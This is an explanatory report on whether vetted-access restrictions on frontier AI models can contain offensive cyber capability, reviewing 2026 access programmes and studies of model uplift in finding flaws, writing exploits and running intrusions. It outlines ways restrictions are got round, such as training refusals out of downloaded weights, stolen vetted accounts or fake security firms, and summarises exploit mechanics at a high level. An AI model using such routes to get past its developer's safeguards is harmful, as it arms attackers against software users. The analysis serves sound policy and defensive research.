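# Can restricting access to frontier AI models contain the spread of offensive cyber capability?

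## What is being restricted, and the argument for restricting it

An access restriction is a rule, made by a company or a state, that limits who may use an AI model or which of its abilities they may use. Since April 2026, the most prominent restrictions have concerned computer security. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, can find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them. Their developers have limited the strongest of these abilities to users whose identity and purpose they have checked, an arrangement called "vetted access". This is meant to give software maintainers time to fix the flaws before criminals and hostile states have equally capable models.

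### From flaw to fix

The US company Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. The mistake let anyone crash an OpenBSD machine remotely just by connecting to it. A flaw like this, which could let someone break a program's security, is called a vulnerability. An exploit is the code or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect, in this case the network traffic that causes the crash.

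A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Anthropic reported the one in OpenBSD to the project's maintainers, who patched it. But a patch protects only the machines whose operators install it, and some take months. A vulnerability whose fix is public but not installed everywhere is an N-day. It can be easier to attack than a zero-day, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

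Attackers and defenders need the same skill at every stage, including writing exploits. Maintainers want an exploit because it proves that the flaw is real and lets them test whether the patch works.

### What a developer can control

Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. With a closed model, the file stays on the developer's computers and users can reach the model only through the developer's service, so the developer can ask for identification, screen requests with a second program called a classifier, store conversations for review, or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the file, and nobody can recall it.

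Few controls remain effective once users can download a model's weights. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will still refuse them after download, but a user with modest skill can train this behaviour away. If the developer kept certain material out of the training data, the downloaded model will also lack that knowledge, which takes more work to add. Licence terms and criminal law still apply, but enforcing them requires identifying the user. A firm that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers can screen their requests, but the customers can switch to another host or run the model themselves. Developers can check identities, monitor use and withdraw access only when the model runs on a server they control.

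Access restrictions like those of 2026 therefore work only on closed models. They don't stop an attacker who can get a substitute, meaning another model or tool good enough for the same task.

### The arrangements of 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI opened a programme named Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its model GPT‑5.3‑Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a programmer about to repair some code and someone planning a break-in may use the same words to ask for its vulnerabilities. OpenAI therefore based access on who was asking. Users who verified their identity would be refused less often, and security teams that needed still more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI also forecast that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

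Anthropic went further on 7 April and withheld a whole model. Under Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report within 90 days on what it had learned. It had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally, and would release models of that class to the public only once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

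A week later OpenAI announced that it was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of its current model with fewer restrictions. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic had picked organisations by how much of the world depends on their code, whereas OpenAI wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that anyone could try to meet. In practice the two approaches differed less, because OpenAI also limited GPT‑5.4‑Cyber at first to security vendors, organisations and researchers that it had vetted.

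By May the OpenAI programme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with an N-day, a flaw in a popular web-programming library that its developers had disclosed in December 2025. When asked to write an exploit for the flaw, the default GPT‑5.5 declined and offered harmless alternatives, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. GPT‑5.5 still declined when the verified defender asked it to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the version for a small group of specialists, built the attack. OpenAI planned to keep blocking password theft and malware deployment even for approved users. It trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more skilled than the ordinary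 model, so at this stage the levels differed more in what the models would refuse than in what they could do.

Anthropic adopted a similar design in June. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share a base model but have different guardrails. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly this changed.

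This may be partly because Anthropic settled for safeguards that were strong but imprecise. Dianne Penn, a product head at the company, told Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the launch settings were deliberately conservative and would turn some legitimate security work away from Fable 5.

This pairing of a safeguarded public model with a freer one for vetted users has lasted, apart from an interruption that began in June, when a US export-control directive suspended access to both models. In August, OpenAI reorganised its programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and added another specialist model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the company had postponed its next general model, Astra, because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in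 safety tests. According to The Next Web, the conditions of entry to Daybreak include monitoring, legal attestations and, for individual accounts from September, a hardware security key.

### How things stand in December 2026

Anthropic currently offers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Paying customers can use Fable 5.2. When its safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, most Claude applications pass the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to the *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. Mythos 5.2 is open to those who pass the three-tier vetting in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which took in the Glasswing members in October.

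OpenAI released GPT‑6 Cyber, its newest specialist model, on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. OpenAI first gave it to a small number of Daybreak Red customers and still required separate approval for it at the end of November. Google has a program for vetted defenders as well. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that this program, the Fairwind Program, gives them the frontier model Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails.

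| Tier | Who may apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
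| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking patches; fewer refusals on some models, though not by default on the newest |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing and vulnerability research; access to the specialist Cyber models |

The checks get stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Anthropic's Defense Access shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and can expect a decision in about two days. A company's in-house attack team applying for Red Team Access must attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, and supply evidence of its work, such as professional certifications. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government. Most participants must accept data retention so that Anthropic can watch for misuse. Every tier bans extortion,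 denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

Access is much less restricted than it was in April, when Mythos Preview was available only to about fifty institutions that Anthropic had chosen. A freelance researcher with a passport and a paid account can now apply to use its successor, though with more safeguards than a professional attack team would have.

### Three things "containment" can mean

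Supporters and critics of restriction often argue past each other because the word "containment" covers three claims of very different strength.

Denial means that attackers never get the capability. It would work only if every developer able to build such a model guarded it indefinitely and nobody stole the weights. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises this. Anthropic wrote in April that such capabilities would spread before long, and in June it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

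Delay means that attackers get the capability later than defenders do. The head start is the period when selected defenders have it and attackers don't. Both companies base their public case for restriction on delay. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes equipping trusted defenders "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". Delay reduces the damage only if people use the time, for example to install patches. Otherwise, the same damage happens later.

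The most modest claim is that restriction creates a skill barrier by keeping the capability from people who could not attack without help. An intelligence service with its own researchers might manage with weaker models or build its own, while someone who has never written an exploit would have no other way to attack. Anthropic relied partly on this idea in its April announcement, arguing that many flaws had posed little danger for years because only a few experts could find and use them. The skill barrier may still stop novices after restriction no longer delays professionals, but it can disappear quickly if one of those professionals packages an open-weight model into a tool that anyone can run.

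Evidence can refute one of these claims without affecting another. Suppose a professional team worked for weeks and got a free model to find and exploit flaws as well as Mythos Preview does. Restricting access would then no longer deny the capability to attackers that skilled or preserve a head start against them, but the skill barrier would remain for less skilled attackers.

### The argument in five premises

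None of the companies has set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but their statements fit together into one:

Premise 1: The restricted model adds something that attackers lack.

Premise 2: Substitutes arrive slowly.

Premise 3: Defenders use the time to make software safer.

Premise 4: A rule can separate attack from defence well enough to stop most of the one without stopping most of the other.

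Premise 5: The cost to defenders who are left out is smaller than the harm avoided.

Conclusion: Restricting access to the model does more good than harm.

The first premise concerns marginal uplift, which is what a model adds to an attacker's ability beyond the tools the attacker could use anyway. The right baseline is an attacker who already has older AI models, automated scanners and perhaps years of experience. Uplift can therefore vary between attackers, and a model that greatly expands what a novice can do may save an expert only a few days.

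How soon attackers get a substitute for a restricted model depends partly on the lag, the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 12 months is for how long rival companies will take to catch up, which is different from this lag. A rival's closed model would give attackers little if it had good safeguards, but without them it would end the head start even if no one could download it. Attackers could also get access to the restricted model itself by stealing a vetted user's account or passing the vetting under false pretences.

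The third premise requires more than finding flaws. The OpenBSD mistake remained dangerous to a given firewall until its operator installed the patch. By June, Anthropic itself said the bottleneck was verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Each published fix also creates an N-day, which an attacker can exploit with a weaker model than it took to find the original flaw. If a burst of discoveries comes faster than users can install the patches, some users could be worse off for a while.

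The fourth premise faces the difficulty that OpenAI started from, which is that the text of a request may not reveal its purpose. The developer then has to judge by the person, the system under test and the pattern of use, and may wrongly grant or refuse access. A criminal group may gain access by setting up a plausible security firm, while a volunteer who maintains an important piece of free software may be refused for having no employer or certificate to show.

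That volunteer also matters to the fifth premise, which compares the harm that restriction prevents with the harm it does to excluded defenders. Both are hard to observe, because the first consists of attacks that did not happen and the second largely of flaws that defenders would have found and fixed with the better model. In June 2026, Axios put the number of companies and governments with access to Mythos Preview at more than 200, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools available.

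## How much the restricted model adds to what attackers already have

The first premise of the argument for restriction concerns marginal uplift, which for one attacker and one task is a simple subtraction:

uplift = (chance of success with the restricted model) − (chance of success with the best alternative)

How much the restricted model adds depends heavily on which baseline one picks for the attacker's chance of success with the best alternative. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave several Anthropic models 18 security patches for the Firefox browser and asked them to attack the flaws that the patches fix. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits, so an attacker who could write none alone would gain eight. Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, produced two, so an attacker who already had it would gain six. The gain might be larger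 than six in practice, because the researchers, who work for Anthropic, had turned off the public models' safeguards, and an attacker might have got fewer than two exploits from Opus 4.8 with them on.

Developers have not agreed on what kind of attacker to use as a baseline. Zhang (2026) compared the safety policies of twelve AI companies as of April 2026 in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Amazon's policy described an attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, Google DeepMind's mentioned well-resourced states, and Anthropic's did not describe a cyber attacker.

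How much the model adds depends on the task as much as on the attacker. Finding a flaw, building an exploit for it and running a whole intrusion (entering a network, moving from machine to machine and reaching the target) are separate abilities, and a model can add a lot to one and little to another. Much of the dispute about Mythos Preview comes from people using a result about one ability as evidence about another.

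### Finding flaws

The sceptics' best-known evidence came within days of Anthropic's announcement, in Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. He extracted the code containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and sent it to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight. Each model got a single request and no tools.

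One of the flaws was in the file-sharing service of the FreeBSD operating system. The service copied network data into a 128-byte space without checking that it would fit, so an attacker could overwrite the neighbouring memory and take control of the machine. All eight models spotted the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments).

The other was the much subtler 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD. OpenBSD tracks data in a connection with numbers that eventually wrap around to zero, and a sender could pick a number that passed two checks when no number should have passed both. Only one model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, identified the whole mechanism. Kimi K2 identified part of it, and Qwen3 32B labeled the code robust. Fort concluded that the ability to find flaws was already widely accessible and that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive it was.

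One objection is that Fort had already done most of the search. A large codebase can have hundreds of thousands of files, and a model that recognises a flaw in twenty lines of code may never reach those lines unaided. A former penetration tester also pointed out, in the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, that the OpenBSD prompt told the models to think about numbers wrapping around. Fort acknowledged both points and described the scores as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

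In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning software, measured how much the search matters. It ran three leading closed models and two that it classed as open-source on the same two flaws, eight times each. When the models had the whole file, none gave a fully correct account of either flaw, and Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD one every time. When Opus 4.6 had only the function that contained the OpenBSD flaw, it described the flaw completely once and got two of its three elements in the other seven runs. Even the whole file was a large hint, since an attacker starting from nothing would have had to choose which file to examine.

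A further test also made Fort's result of eight out of eight much less impressive. After a reader reported that one of the small models also found a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code, AISLE ran the flawed and repaired versions through its models three times each. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, but three other models flagged the repaired code as vulnerable in every run. A model that reports a vulnerability in both versions doesn't help an attacker decide where to look, even if its explanation of the real flaw is right.

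*Will It Mythos?* (2026), an independent test published on the blog *I've done some things*, came closer to a real search. Its author collected nine flaws that Anthropic credited to Mythos, restored the code to its state before the fixes, and confirmed that a strong model could understand each flaw when pointed at it. The tested models then got the name of the file containing the flaw, basic tools and the rest of the code, but no description of what to look for. The author argued that naming the file reveals little, because auditors routinely review a project one file at a time.

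An open-weight Gemma 4 model detected four of the nine flaws without a false alarm, matching GPT‑5.5. This is some evidence that free models can do part of what Mythos did, but the sample is tiny. The author ran each model once per flaw, and Gemma 4 got extra attempts because its server kept crashing. Four out of nine is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 14% and 79%. The test also favours Mythos because it includes only flaws that Mythos had found. Mythos would therefore score nine out of nine by construction, and the test can't count flaws that other models find and Mythos misses.

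Other public models have done better with help from the software around them. In Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, the researchers divided the code into chunks, and Opus 4.6 then found both of the flaws that Fort had used.

Evidence from real software is also mixed. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public record by the research group Epoch AI, includes counts of newly catalogued vulnerabilities at 21 organisations. Serious ones exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also came with a large supply of usage credits, and nobody knows how many of these flaws older models would have found with the same money.

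The library curl, which programs use to transfer data, is a harder test because its maintainers had already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the maintainer saw no evidence that it outperformed the earlier tools. Firefox's developers, by contrast, fixed 423 security flaws in April and attributed 271 of them to Mythos, according to the penetration tester's essay. The two results are compatible because a browser has far more code exposed to attack than curl does.

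Mythos's advantage also depends on the type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers flaws that let one user of a website open another user's records. Mythos placed 15th of 17 configurations by the share of known flaws it found, behind an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run. Semgrep graded Mythos by a different method from the others, so the exact ranking deserves little weight, but the result makes it unlikely that Mythos has a large lead on every kind of flaw.

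Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities, but that earlier models had been too. Epoch saw a clearer advantage in the model's fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. That helps attackers as well as defenders, since both have to test suspected flaws before any are useful. Even so, the public evidence doesn't establish that Mythos Preview would greatly help an attacker find vulnerabilities if they already have a good public model and are willing to run it many times.

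### Building exploits

The gap is much wider in exploit development. Anthropic originally tested the models on a set of flaws in Firefox 147, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

The N-day study is more detailed because it measured two stages separately. A model first had to write code that crashed the unpatched software but not the patched version, which showed that it had found the right flaw and could trigger it. It then had to turn the crash into control of the program or the machine.

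For Firefox, the researchers gave the models the published source code changes, the component's name and the severity rating, but no internet access. To pass the exploit stage, a model's code had to read a secret from a file that Firefox's JavaScript engine should not be able to reach. Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, so for Windows the models worked from the compiled programs before and after each patch, an automated reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short public notice. All 21 Windows flaws were in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and to succeed a model had to get from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

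| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, crash only the unpatched version (18 flaws) | 14 | 11 |
| Firefox, working exploit (18 flaws) | 8 | 2 |
| Windows, crash the kernel (21 flaws) | 18 | 15 |
| Windows, full control (21 flaws) | 8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 was only three flaws behind Mythos Preview at the crash stage on both systems, but it rarely got further. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about twelve hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model use, or about $2,000 each. One of them attacked a flaw Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited.

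These numbers come from the company that built the model and decided to restrict it, though the grading was strict. For Windows, the researchers recompiled each submitted exploit, ran it on a fresh machine and checked whether the user's rights had changed. A more important limit is that the tests covered only part of an attack. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine on its own, without the full browser's further defences. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also noted that a real campaign requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

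Outside tests support the same conclusion. ExploitBench is a set of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to the penetration tester's essay, Mythos Preview reached the highest level of exploitation on 16 to 18 of them, while GPT‑5.5 did so on one or two.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT‑5.5 was about three months ahead. Seven months is a large jump for one release, but at the trend's pace, the best models would have reached this level by about the end of 2026.

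Public models could already build some serious exploits. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a post on a blog critical of Anthropic, reports that the security firm Calif.io asked Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the FreeBSD flaw in March, three days after its disclosure. The model produced two working exploits in about four hours, more than a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An attacker with Opus 4.6 did not need a restricted model for this flaw. But the flaw was an easy target because FreeBSD lacked two common protections, one that makes memory layout harder to predict and one that makes memory overwrites easier to detect.

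Fort also asked the cheap models how they would exploit it, and they got the general technique right. Mythos Preview had worked around a shortage of space by splitting the attack across 15 requests, which none of the cheap models suggested. Some suggested other solutions that looked plausible, but nobody ran them, so they can't count as exploits.

### Running a whole intrusion

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested whether models can carry out an attack from start to finish. Its test network, The Last Ones, simulates a small company's systems, with several machines and a chain of weaknesses that each open the way to the next. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for all 32.

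AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the first results. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it at all. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. AISI also tested the models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which they break into a small test system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises.

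The difference between 16 and 22 steps may matter more than it looks, because small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long chain. Suppose an attack has 32 independent steps that must all succeed. An attacker who succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish about one attempt in five, while one who succeeds 98% of the time will finish about one in two.

However, a public competitor soon matched the earlier version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT‑5.5 also finished 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6. Epoch AI identified the newer version as the one Glasswing members received. People who said Mythos Preview was no better than GPT‑5.5 were often relying on tests of the earlier version.

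The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes real intrusions difficult. It has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The model also doesn't have to break in from outside. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

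That gap explains some of the scepticism among security professionals. Isaac Evans, chief executive of Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), but thought the public reaction went beyond what anyone knew about its effects in practice.

Money affects the results too. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found across a range of benchmarks that newer models tend to pull ahead when given large compute budgets. They argued that high-budget scores show what well-resourced attackers could achieve, while low-budget scores better reflect misuse by people with few resources. The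 same model may therefore give a rich attacker more uplift than a poor one.

### Novices, criminal groups and states

Novices had little success hacking with earlier AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift trial by the US research organisation RAND, in which novices attempted hacking exercises with the help of chatbots from August 2025. They had eight hours for the harder exercises but almost never solved them, and the measured uplift was not statistically significant.

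In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a public tool that lets a model run commands by itself. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each exercise in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only slightly, to deal with stuck processes.

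Public models already made success almost certain in exercises like these, so a restricted model could add almost nothing. Mythos Preview might still help novices with harder tasks. Xiao and colleagues wrote that a lone operator with no specialised expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits, but security researchers set up their tests, and the team did not try them with novices.

Early users of Mythos Preview and its competitors say the models still need considerable human expertise, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). In a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, AI agents raised the output of experienced teams and did less for weaker ones, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). A contest is weaker evidence than a trial with randomly assigned groups,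 but both reports suggest that getting the most out of these models takes some skill.

Criminal groups would probably gain more from Mythos Preview than novices would. They already know how to get into a company's systems, for instance with a stolen password, and how to make money from that access. Fewer people can write exploits, and that is the skill in which Mythos Preview most clearly outperformed the public models. An intruder who controls one employee's account needs the kind of Windows exploit that Mythos Preview built eight times and Opus 4.8 never built.

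Attackers with small budgets could also afford these exploits. Zhang cites RAND's five levels of attacker, which run from amateurs to the top state operations. The second level is a single skilled professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000, enough for about five exploits at roughly $2,000 each. But this is an inference from the components of an attack, since none of these studies gave the model to a criminal group. A group that relies on stolen passwords and widely available exploits may have little use for new ones.

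A state intelligence service has its own exploit writers, so it would mainly gain speed and volume from the model. This could still matter for N-days. The security company Mandiant found in 2020 that 16 of 25 such flaws had taken attackers a month or more to exploit. Microsoft's automatic update service typically offers a patch to 90% of a company's enrolled machines within seven days and forces a restart on the eleventh. Most of those machines are therefore patched before an exploit that takes a month is ready, but an exploit written in a few hours can reach nearly all of them.

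## Whether the capability lies in the model or in the software around it

A language model on its own only produces text. To search a large program for flaws, it needs other software that opens files, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and keeps a record of what it has tried. Engineers call this software a harness or scaffold. The simplest harness is a loop in which the model writes one command after another. More elaborate ones divide the work among several agents, which are copies of a model with different instructions. One agent might suggest possible flaws while another tries to trigger them and a third discards the suggestions that failed.

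Access restrictions apply to the model but not to the harness, which is ordinary software that a skilled programmer can write and anyone can copy. If much of the capability comes from the harness, an attacker might make up for a weaker model with a better harness, and withholding the stronger model would achieve less.

A better harness weakens the case for restricting a model only if it helps the weaker, freely available model more than the restricted one. Suppose an attacker's free model succeeds at some task 10% of the time and the restricted model 40%. If a better harness raises these rates to 40% and 70%, the attacker becomes much more dangerous, but access to the restricted model would still add 30 percentage points. If the harness raises them to 40% and 50%, access would add only 10.

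### A pipeline that did the model's work

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, studied an extreme case, a very small model with a great deal of software around it. The model, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, has 1.2 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. The researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws and some safe code that looked dangerous.

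The full pipeline first had seven agents examine the source code, helped by fixed text patterns that match risky code. It then fed the running program malformed inputs, many written by hand in advance, while a standard tool checked for memory errors. The pipeline recovered all nine flaws in about four minutes.

The researchers then removed the handwritten inputs, the text patterns and a step that corrected the model's labels. The model now had to invent its own inputs, and none triggered a flaw, so it scored 0 of 9 by crash verification. It cited the faulty source line for 2 of the 9 and correctly named the type of flaw for only one.

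Reporting that a tiny model found all nine flaws would credit it with work done by older techniques. The text patterns and handwritten inputs accounted for seven of the nine, and the one finding credited to the model duplicated something an ordinary search had already found. The model was nearly useless on its own, and a person without AI could have used most of the pipeline, so this result doesn't show that small models are dangerous.

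The perfect score is also weak evidence about other software. Riegler and colleagues tested one small target and revised the pipeline through five versions against the same nine flaws. They caught the last flaw only after adding a search for its pattern. An earlier version reported a false 100% because it read the answers from comments in the code. The researchers acknowledge these limits and base their argument on the gap between the two configurations. They also didn't vary the size of the model, so they can't say whether a larger one would have succeeded without the pipeline.

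The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to read evaluations than about what attackers can do. A score measures a model and its harness together, which is why a proposed severity scale for safeguard failures compares each failure with what public tools achieve in an equivalent harness. Evidence on whether a harness can replace a restricted model has to come from stronger models and real software.

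### Open-weight models in better harnesses

*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentFlow, a system that designs harnesses automatically. A model proposes a harness, AgentFlow runs it, and the model examines what happened inside the target program, including any crashes and which code ran. The model uses this to identify which part of the harness failed, then rewrites that part and tries again.

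The first benchmark they used, TerminalBench-2, consists of 89 long command-line tasks. Riegler and colleagues report that public harnesses running the same model had pass rates from about 20% to 80% on it. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the fixed model, AgentFlow's harness improved from 35.2% to 84.3%, according to the *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026). However, TerminalBench-2 tests general computer work, so the fourfold range may not carry over to hacking.

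The team then used AgentFlow with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to search Google's Chrome browser for vulnerabilities. It found ten that were previously unknown, all of which Google confirmed. Two were critical and could let an attacker escape the sandbox, which separates a web page's code from the rest of the computer. Google patched one of the two on 31 March, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Kimi K2.5 also designed the harness, so no restricted model was involved.

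This is strong evidence that attackers could find serious flaws in heavily tested software without a restricted model. But the Chrome run used 192 GPUs, the processors that run AI models, for seven days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost roughly $65,000, several times the $10,000 budget of the lone professional in RAND's second level of attackers. The result also concerns finding flaws, whereas Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in building exploits. It also doesn't show how much more Mythos Preview would have found with the same harness and hardware.

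Niels Provos got results with far less money, as he describes in APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026). His open-source harness, IronCurtain, has a coordinating agent that never reads the code being examined. It works from a written journal and sends other agents to form hypotheses and test them by running code. An early version using the public model Sonnet 4.6 identified the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug that Anthropic publicised, which was in code Provos himself had added in 1998. However, he had pointed the harness at the right code and had to steer a second model by hand to confirm the bug.

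Provos later ran the same harness with the open-weight model GLM 5.1. This combination found an unreported 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library, and an investigation of this kind cost roughly $30. But a smaller model, a distilled version of Qwen 3.5, couldn't run the workflow at all. Provos also used Claude Opus 4.7 to assess how serious the new flaw was. In his view, the harness supplies the capability, and the model's quality sets a minimum for what a harness can get out of it.

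Results like this have since become more reliable. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at the US standards agency NIST and two universities, cites a test from October of a published harness running DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model. In that test, 94.5% of the reported flaws proved real, but this figure doesn't measure how many flaws the system missed. The survey counts a public model in a private harness as a private system, because outsiders can't use it.

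### Does the harness narrow the gap?

*Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct answer. The researchers kept the models and the rest of the harness fixed and changed only the playbook, a written plan for the work. GLM 5.1 started with an empty playbook, tried to find known flaws, and revised the playbook based on the ones it missed. The researchers then gave the finished playbook, with minor adaptations, to two smaller open-weight models. They tested all three models on 371 serious flaws disclosed in the first four months of 2026.

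| Model | Flaws found without the playbook | Flaws found with it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 36 (9.7%) | 42 (11.3%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9 (2.4%) | 24 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 (1.1%) | 17 (4.6%) |

The weaker models gained more from the playbook, which cut GLM 5.1's lead over Qwen3.6-27B by a third, from 27 flaws to 18. This suggests that a harness can partly replace a better model, at least among these three. But every score stayed low, and the weakest model remained unreliable. When the researchers checked a sample of its other serious reports, about two thirds were false. Wang and colleagues don't claim that a procedure can replace a model's ability.

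Mozilla's experience, by contrast, suggests that a good harness makes a restricted model more useful to a team. Mozilla built its own harness for Firefox and began with Opus 4.6, which already found many unknown flaws. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and then to 423 in April, when most came from Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement to both better models and better harnesses. The model can't account for the whole rise, since Mozilla was also expanding the pipeline and more than 100 people contributed code. Still, Mozilla found that a stronger model improved every stage, from finding a flaw to building a test case that demonstrated it.

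A harness hasn't been enough for some tasks. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tests agents on long security tasks in browser engines. Its analysis of the effort behind successes and failures excludes the open-weight models, which had verified too few flaws to compare.

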